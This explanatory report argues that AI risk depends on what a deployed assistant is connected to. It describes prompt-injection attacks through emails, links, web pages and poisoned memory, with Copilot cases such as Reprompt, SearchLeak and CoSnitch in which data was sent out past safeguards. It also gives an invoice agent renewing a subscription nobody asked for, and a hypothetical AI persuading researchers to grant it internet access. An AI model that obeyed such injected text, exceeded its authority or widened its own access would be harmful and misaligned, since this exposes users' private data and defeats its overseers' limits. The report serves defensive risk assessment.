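# Assessing AI risk by what a system is connected to, not only by what its model can do

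## What a model flaw needs in order to cause harm

An AI assistant is a product built around a language model, a program that responds to text with more text. Companies put the same model into many different products. One may offer only a chat window, while another lets the model search a company's mail, edit its files and place orders. Tests of the model on its own show what it can do, its *capability*, and where it misbehaves. But a weakness in its behaviour, a *model flaw*, does damage only through what a particular product lets the model reach. Assessing risk by connections means asking, for each product, which data, tools and people a misbehaving model could reach.

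This example holds a single flaw constant. An assistant reads an email with a line telling it to collect the password-reset messages in the mailbox and forward them to a stranger, and the assistant obeys.

Suppose first that the assistant is a chat window with no connections, and the user has pasted in the email to get a summary. The model can't search a mailbox or forward anything. It can still cause harm by writing something false or manipulative. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) warned that people may rely too much on a chatbot's confident tone, and that a hijacked chatbot could persuade users to disclose personal data. But these harms occur only if a person reads the answer and acts on it.

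Once the assistant has permission to read the mailbox, nobody has to paste the email any more, since anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model by sending a message. The model can also find the password resets, but it cannot send them out unless the product leaves a side route open, such as a link in the answer that carries data out when the user clicks it. It can also misreport what is in the mailbox. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*: a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Leaving the message out requires only read access, while marking it as read requires permission to change the mailbox.

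If the assistant also has permission to send messages and change files, the stranger's instruction works as written. The assistant sends out the password resets and can delete the originals. It can also mail the same instruction to other people whose assistants read their mail, a self-spreading attack that Greshake and colleagues compared to a computer worm.

The model and the email are the same in each product. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) make the general point that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot with no access to other systems and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

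### How a connected assistant works

A language model cannot send an email itself. It has to request the action from other software, as Anthropic's developer documentation explains in *How tool use works*. The application gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. If the model picks a tool, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs, such as "search mail" and a search term. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. An *agent* is a system that repeats this loop by itself, choosing and carrying out one action after another. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts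 agents with a standalone model, whose effect on the world is "textual impact only".

The software acts under some account, perhaps the user's own login or one that an administrator created for the assistant. In the guide *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, tells reviewers to find out whose identity each action runs under. A mail server checks that the login is valid and then sends the message, regardless of whose idea it was.

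Because software carries out the model's requests, a product can also refuse them at that point. According to OpenAI's security overview for workspace agents in ChatGPT, businesses that build these agents can let them write only through apps the business has enabled and within the permissions of each connection, and by default a person must approve each write. The loop itself provides none of these controls. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the program that runs the loop, which engineers call a *harness*, does not isolate the agent by itself; isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it.

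The results come back as text. A web page, a calendar entry and a message from a stranger all enter the same conversation as the user's request, which is how the problem with the email starts.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model act for the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a box meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Greshake and colleagues introduced the *indirect* form, in which the attacker never talks to the model but plants the text in something the product will later fetch. Injection overlaps with *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, but an injected instruction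 can be for something those rules allow, such as forwarding an email.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models offer no equivalent. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score job applications. The model receives the recruiter's criteria and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. If the CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve the candidate, nothing in how the model works marks that line as data rather than an instruction.

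Developers label each part of a conversation as coming from the user or from a tool, and they train models to give tool results less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how well models keep track of these labels internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that only the labels distinguished the classes. On a real conversation, the probes still classified text by its style. Passages written in the style of a given speaker scored almost the same with the right label, the wrong label or no label. This matters because whoever writes an email chooses its style, even though the developer controls its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion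 to 70% where they measured the most.

Changing how a model is built can reduce this problem, but hasn't eliminated it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the input stage so that words arriving as data get a different numerical representation from the same words arriving as instructions. Models with this change kept the two apart much better and resisted more attacks on standard tests, with no loss of performance. David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as SQL injection, and recommends planning for attacks that get through and reducing their likelihood or impact.

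### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

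Such a program is a *confused deputy*: it has its own authority, and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep the two apart. The timing of the error matters most here. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when first written, and nobody changed it afterwards. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when the company added the new permission.

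An assistant with a mailbox is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the owner's authority over the mail and takes in text from everyone who writes. The compiler could be changed to specify which authority it was using, since its programmers knew which purpose each line of code served. But a model that cannot reliably tell whose words it is acting on cannot reliably specify this either. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assess the impact of an injection as if the attacker had been given the assistant's tools.

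If the deputy will sometimes be confused, the remaining way to limit the harm is to limit its authority. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the classic statement of the rule, and it uses an airline's booking system to illustrate differing authority. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for the flights they are responsible for. The airline may want to keep these lists from the reservation agent so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management.

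Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws, so they offered least privilege and seven other principles as ways to reduce "both the number and the seriousness" of the flaws that remain. The first benefit they claimed for least privilege was that it limits damage from accident or error, which can happen without an attacker. In a modern example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor is approved and the sum is under the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract nobody asked for. The agent's valid login gave it access to the payment system, but renewing the subscription was not part of its job.

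### Likelihood, severity and the footprint

Security assessors commonly treat risk as likelihood times severity, the chance of a bad event multiplied by how bad it would be. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add exposure as a third ingredient. For prompt injection the pieces fit together roughly like this:

risk = chance that hostile text reaches the model × chance that the model obeys it × severity of what follows

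This is a way of keeping the questions apart, and nobody should expect to fill in all three numbers with any precision.

A model's robustness can change the middle term a lot. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Most of the models were from 2025, and at least some attempts succeeded against every one. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Real attackers seldom have this information, so these figures are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

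Even a low success rate gives limited protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting through at least once at the lower rate, and would almost certainly get through at the higher one. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording may also resist similar ones.

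An assessor also can't infer a model's robustness from its age or general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across developers. Clinton writes that models are getting "meaningfully better" at resisting injection as they become more capable, which may well be true of some developers' models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but in only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

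Permission to send mail raises only the third term, because an instruction the model obeys can now have wider effects. Access to the open web mainly raises the first, because strangers write web pages, although Willison points out that a tool able to make a web request can also send stolen data out in it. Connecting a mailbox raises both the chance of an attack and the damage a successful one can do, because anyone can send messages to it and it is full of private material.

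If an agent takes in nothing that an attacker could have written or altered, Clinton puts the risk specific to agents at "near zero". That seems right about injection, but the invoice agent needed no attacker to cause harm. The condition is also hard to meet. Clinton's own example of an agent with no untrusted input reads production logs and internal chat, and logs often record text that outsiders typed.

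A more capable model can do more harm through the same tools because, as Greshake and colleagues observed, an attacker may only have to state a goal and can leave the model to work out the steps. Still, no test of the model alone will reveal which customers have connected it to their payroll.

In this report, a deployed AI system's *integration footprint* is everything it connects to: data stores, tools, accounts, outward channels and users. This term is not standard. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses *affordances* for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its present setting. OpenAI uses *reachable surface* for the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can get to. Security teams also use *blast radius*, which strictly means the harm a mistaken or hijacked system could do. That harm is a consequence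 of the footprint, but people often use the phrase for both. Users are part of the footprint because a person who trusts an answer and acts on it is also a connection. In the bare chat window, that person was the only connection the email's author had.

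## What testing the model can settle, and what depends on the deployment

An assessor can examine either the model by itself or a finished product with its accounts and permissions in place. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, concentrate on the model because they finish it before they know what their customers will connect it to. Assessing the model by itself works well for some harms but can't work for others.

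### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. The developer describes in advance which abilities would make a model count as dangerous, tests new models for them, and strengthens its protections if a model has one or comes close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve policies set thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

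Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for instance by designing something new. To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risks, Anthropic ran *uplift trials*, which measure how much a novice gains from having the model. It also tested the model on parts of the process of acquiring a pathogen and on a public set of biology questions.

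When a model reaches a threshold, developers limit what the released version will answer. They also guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without those limits. OpenAI's policy rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

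Recent models have reached some of these levels. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), its report on testing the model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

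These definitions seldom mention connections, but OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology does. A model also reaches that threshold if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and can then carry out the whole process of producing a biological threat without human intervention. The condition is about what the model could do if connected to a laboratory, so a model can meet it even if no customer has made that connection.

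### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that work on the model alone can achieve only a limited amount. Their argument is mainly about misuse, where the danger comes from the user and whatever makes a request dangerous is usually outside what the model is given. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment, as plenty of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

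Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that never wrote anything false, by having it summarize the news accurately and adding the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Developers can also review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than judging each request as it arrives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same gap in the model's knowledge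 but proposes to fill it by having the provider verify who its users are and give sensitive answers only to verified users.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. They then reclassified that example as one where the harm depends on context, while accepting that refusing all nude images may be a worthwhile tradeoff.

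The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level. O'Keefe wrote that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are "not helpful".

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor said that aligning models and attacking them in tests is not useless, and O'Keefe accepted that many of their points were important. They were also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is about where anyone can answer a safety question. Those places can differ for the same harm. A developer can intervene on the model by training it to resist instructions hidden in emails, without knowing how badly a failure would hurt a particular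 customer.

### Weapons advice and stolen mail

To give advice on making a biological weapon, a model only needs to be connected to a person who reads its answers, and every chat product provides that. A trial in which a novice uses the model is therefore a fair imitation of real use. If the model can't help the novice, a plain chat product built on it probably can't either.

Narayanan and Kapoor used this harm to support their own view. They argued that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. They also argued that most questions a weapon-maker would ask are ordinary questions about biology. The first argument has held up less well. It depends on how much a model adds to what is already available, which is a question about capability that developers can test.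 METR quotes OpenAI's finding in 2025, a year after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, that models such as deep research, before safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The argument about ordinary questions still stands. A model that can help will often be unable to tell a student from a terrorist, so whoever deploys it has to decide who may ask.

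Theft of a company's mail is a much harder case for the threshold method. It requires the ability to find a message, copy its text and send it on. Any office assistant needs these abilities, so no developer would set a danger threshold at them. How often a model obeys a hidden instruction varies widely between models, even under identical permissions. A laboratory test can measure this rate, but it can't show what a given customer's assistant has access to.

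The argument about missing context seems weaker for prompt injection, which Narayanan and Kapoor set apart from the misuse they were discussing. They thought their reasoning applied "less strongly" to such failures. A request for a phishing email may contain no sign of a bad purpose, but an email telling an assistant to forward password resets to a stranger contains an obvious one. Better training could help the model use that evidence, which is already in its input. But however well the model is trained, it can't provide an estimate of the loss if it fails.

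### From capability to effect

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) traces an AI system's effects on the world back through a single chain of causes that includes both the model and its surroundings. The effects come from the system's *behaviours*, meaning what it actually does. Its behaviours depend on what it is able to do, what it tends to do (its *propensities*), and its affordances. These in turn depend on the training, the data and computing power used for it, the developer's security, decisions about deployment, and the institutions that govern all of this.

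The framework divides capabilities according to how they depend on affordances:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

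Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can get the sum by finding an online calculator.

An assistant that can read someone's mail and open links has those two contextual capabilities. If the mailbox receives password-reset links, the assistant may also be able to get into some of the owner's other accounts, although nobody granted it access to them. Connecting the mailbox doesn't change the model's absolute capabilities, so the model would score the same on capability tests, even though the product could do more harm.

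For this reason Sharkey and colleagues recommended auditing proposed changes in affordances, in which they included new tools and plugins, release to more people, and any change to the guardrails. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. Developers would widen access in stages, beginning with trusted researchers. The proposal addresses the problem in Hardy's story of the compiler, whose code became dangerous when the company gave it a new permission.

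This rule would be very demanding for ordinary office software. Sharkey and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks and deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility. They also left open who should do the auditing. In many companies an administrator can connect a new service to an assistant in a few minutes, and it is hard to imagine involving an outside auditor each time. A lighter version, in which each new permission prompts someone to look at the product again, keeps most of the idea.

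A model's abilities also depend partly on how it is deployed. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues define an AI *system* as the model together with its standing instructions and any database it draws on. A model with no skill at hacking might gain some in a product whose instructions include the manual for a hacking program. Tests of the model alone would then understate the product's danger.

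A very capable system could also expand its own affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine one that can only communicate with researchers through a terminal. If it were persuasive enough, it might convince them to give it internet access. In the framework's terms, its contextual capabilities would be small and its reachable ones dangerously large. A list of connections is a reasonable guide to what most office assistants can affect today, but assessors should rely less on the list alone when a model is better at finding ways around its limits.

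Tests of the model also have a limit, even in biology. A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability by bringing it out once, but to show that the model lacks the ability, the tester would have to rule out every prompt and tool that might bring it out. Sharkey and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour can't do this. Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, are even harder to establish, because the tests have to cover a representative range of a great many situations.

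### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and medical devices have long assessed products in the setting where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety. They use *upstream* safety to mean the work frontier developers do on a model's general capabilities and on the controls they build around it. To show why the setting matters, they imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

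Downstream analysis begins with a *hazard*, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. In *fault tree analysis*, engineers work back from the hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they start with a known way one component can fail and follow the consequences up through the system. Tracing the effects of one hidden instruction in a chat window, a read-only mailbox and a mailbox with permission to send is an informal version of the second method.

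ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows engineers to assess a part "out of context" so that the analysis can be reused in different products. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, or to the rear axle and both front wheels, or only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor can.

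They also argue that, from the downstream point of view, nobody can assess the benefit or risk of a capability apart from its application. Their example is a model that can acquire resources to run more copies of itself, but might use that ability for something as harmless as making pictures of cats. The argument is persuasive for that ability but less so for weapons advice, where the application is nearly always a person asking questions, and an upstream test can examine that directly.

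Developers have begun to borrow a downstream tool, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposal for building safety cases for advanced AI from several standard arguments. Two of these are *inability*, where developers argue that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, and *control*, where they argue that existing measures would prevent one. Of the two, only an inability argument would carry over from the model to every product built on it.

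Leading developers can no longer base their case for safety on their models being unable to help people create biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* (2025) reports that until the spring of 2025, AI companies said their models had no dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to create biological weapons. Their case for safety then rested on *classifiers*, programs that block dangerous answers, and on preventing theft of the model weights. So even for the harm best suited to model testing, the main thing a developer now learns from the test is that it needs safeguards. Finding out whether those safeguards work requires checking each route by which people reach the model.

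A flaw in a widely used model could make thousands of products fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a *common mode failure*. Each customer can limit the damage in its own product, but only someone able to change the model can remove the flaw for all of them, so upstream work still has a large advantage.

### How the law divides the work

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for uses. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single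 steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

*Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, describes the amount of computation as one of the relevant "approximations" for what a model can do. The European Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria, including how many businesses and people use it, how autonomous it is and which tools it has access to. Part of the integration footprint therefore counts even under the half of the law that deals with models.

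The rules for uses depend on what a system is for, regardless of how much computation went into it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and controlling safety components in transport. A general office assistant with access to a mailbox fits none of these examples, but an employer who used the assistant to rank job applicants might bring it under the rules.

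The two halves also take effect at different times, so for at least another year Europe will enforce its rules for models without most of its rules for high-risk uses. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2027, and to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate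 from August 2028.

The United States has also concentrated on models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Late that month, Mowshowitz's *AI #174* described the company's Fable model as still "in limbo". The withdrawn models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. A review before release could detect whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, but it takes place before most customers have connected the model to anything.

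In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to basing regulation on either models or uses. Against model-based rules, they first argue that the computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations proposed in SB 1047, a California bill. Models of this type also do better with more time to work on an answer, which a developer or customer can allow long after training has ended. Dozens of small models working together may also be no safer than one large one. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that this would give developers a reason not to look for them.

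Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules partly because they think such rules come too late. If training has made a model deceptive, its users will seldom be able to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Legislators also can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose system, and a broad definition of regulated uses can include trivial ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a business advertising a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm would influence who saw the advertisement.

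They would regulate the companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. This would also cover risks that belong to no single model, such as poor protection of a secret training method. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal, has since worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, as Mowshowitz reported, was joining OpenAI, which the proposal would cover, in June 2026. The argument doesn't depend on where Ball works, and it matches Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is often a property of "the systems and processes in which a model is embedded".

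Many of those systems, however, belong to customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier developers to build and control the most widely deployed ones, and that may well be true of the assistants themselves. But the customer decides whether to connect an assistant to ten years of contracts and let it send email. A rule that applies only to large developers leaves the customer to assess that decision.

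## One kind of flaw in differently connected assistants

Three attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, all made public in 2026, come close to showing how the damage from one flaw varies between products, though nobody has deliberately run that experiment. In each attack, the target clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot carried out instructions that the attacker had written into the link. The attacks differed in what they could reach. The first mainly exposed the user's chats, the second their work mail and files, and the third any private accounts they had connected.

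### Three attacks that began with a link

Varonis, a company that sells data-security software, found all three attacks. Its *Reprompt* covers the first, which worked against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot Personal keeps a history of the user's conversations and a *memory*, a store of information about the user that carries over between conversations. In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the user's name and location, what it had learned about them, and a summary of their latest conversation. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) adds that the stolen material included details of specific events from the chat history.

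Reprompt needed no connected services, and it kept running after the user closed the chat. Varonis reported it to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines.

The same kind of link worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on its search function, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. Copilot searches with all the permissions of the employee using it, so the attacker's instructions could reach that person's mailbox, calendar and any document they were allowed to open in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's file stores. Varonis says such documents might contain salaries, earnings reports and acquisition plans.

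In the demonstration, the attacker took only the subject line of one email. That can still do damage, because services often put login codes in subject lines, and an attacker can use a code to get into accounts that nobody connected to Copilot.

The third attack also targeted Copilot Personal, this time through connected accounts. Microsoft lets consumers connect Copilot to OneDrive, Outlook.com, Google Drive, Gmail, and Google's calendar and contacts. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that a link could make Copilot search these accounts and send what it found to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved a recent email that contained a password in plain text. In another, it sent out the address of someone who had written to the user. Varonis stresses that neither Gmail nor the system for granting access was at fault, because the user had authorised Copilot to read the mail. As with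 Hardy's compiler, the request that used this permission came from someone else.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Copilot Personal |
| Entry point | Instructions in a link | Instructions in a link | Instructions in a link; a web page in the attack on memory |
| User action needed | One click | One click | One click; a request to summarise the page in the attack on memory |
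| Data reached | Name, location, chat history, memory | Work mail, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive; chat history, memory |
| Fix | Microsoft, 13 January 2026 | Microsoft, June 2026 | Microsoft, 18 August 2026 |
| Evidence of real use | Varonis mentions none | Varonis mentions none | Varonis saw none |

Reprompt and CoSnitch are the closest match, since both affected the consumer product and were unfixed at the same time for a while. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had fixed Reprompt. According to Varonis, instructions arriving through the CoSnitch link had the same powers as a request the user typed. They could reach the user's chats and memory, much as Reprompt did, and also everything in the inbox if the user had connected Gmail. The same flaw in the same product could therefore expose more data for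 one user than for another, depending on a setting each had chosen.

That conclusion is inferred from how Copilot worked. Testing it would mean trying the same link on two accounts, with connectors switched on in only one, and Varonis did not report doing this.

SearchLeak also allows a comparison between two functions of an assistant. Varonis describes Enterprise Search as narrower than ordinary Copilot chat, because it focuses on finding company data and does not generate content or converse broadly. Varonis still judged SearchLeak more dangerous to organisations than Reprompt, because Copilot has the employee's access to sensitive information. A test of what each function can do would probably have ranked ordinary chat as the greater risk.

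Connections also mattered because Microsoft took about four and a half months to fix Reprompt and about eight to fix CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers. Users could not have sped up that fix by installing anything, but until it was made, they could keep their Gmail out of reach of a CoSnitch link by not connecting it. Because "fewer connections mean a smaller blast radius", Varonis advises security teams to check whether each connection is necessary.

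CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, instructions hidden in the page could add an entry to the memory. The entry stayed until the user found it in the settings and deleted it, even if they changed their password or signed out. In one demonstration, Varonis used a planted entry to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. This kind of attack can do harm without any data leaving the account. As in the bare chat window, the harm comes through a person who believes the answer, but here the false answer can appear in a conversation weeks after the user visited the page.

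### What else differed between the attacks

The three attacks differed in more than the accounts involved. The closest thing they had to a common feature was a flaw in how the product accepted requests, which is not strictly a flaw in the model. A link of this kind puts the attacker's words where the user's request belongs. Training a model to give less authority to emails and web pages doesn't help when the product presents a stranger's text as the user's.

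The model's behaviour still mattered after that. In Reprompt, Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server, which a more robust model might have refused to follow. According to Varonis, Copilot usually needed a valid reason to open a web address and could remove sensitive data from what it sent, but Varonis got past both safeguards. The attack on Copilot's memory was ordinary indirect prompt injection.

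Each attack also relied on other faults. SearchLeak combined three: the link, a weakness in how the page displayed Copilot's answers, and a weakness in another Microsoft service that the page was allowed to contact. The last two were familiar kinds of web-security bugs. Varonis states that "each link in the chain is necessary", so fixing any one of the three would have stopped the data from leaking. The employee's permissions determined only how much data an attacker could steal once all three faults were present.

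The attacks also sent data out by different routes. Reprompt and CoSnitch used Copilot's ability to open web addresses, which it needs for summarising pages, while SearchLeak used an image in Copilot's answer. These routes may not carry equal amounts of data. Varonis claims that Reprompt had no limit on the data it could extract, because the attacker's server could keep sending questions based on earlier answers, whereas the SearchLeak demonstration extracted a single subject line. The table's row on data reached therefore lists what an attacker could have searched, which may have been more than they could have extracted in practice.

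Varonis has a commercial interest in these findings, and each of its reports ends with an offer to demonstrate its products. Microsoft's repairs confirm that the flaws existed, but not how much a typical victim would have lost. The reports also don't show how common such flaws are, because researchers seldom publish attacks that failed.

The entry point, at least, does not seem to be unique to Microsoft. Varonis credits the security companies Tenable and LayerX with earlier research on the same link feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Varonis has since announced RovoBlast, a one-click attack on the assistant from Atlassian, a company that sells project management software. That assistant can have access to services including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365.

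The lack of evidence that criminals used these flaws is only partly reassuring, because such attacks can be hard to detect. In CoSnitch, the request that carried data out of a company's network looked like Copilot opening any other web page. Varonis warns that most monitoring tools miss unusual access through Copilot. In Reprompt, the first instruction did not reveal the attacker's later requests, so someone who found the link afterwards could not tell from it what data had been taken. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is better placed to look for such attacks than an outside security software company.

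### Attacks that needed only an email

In June 2025, before any of the Varonis reports, researchers at the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email and, unlike a malicious link, did not require anyone to click. Fortune (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Attackers could have used it to take sensitive information from the apps and data sources connected to Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw and stated that attackers had not used it to access customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

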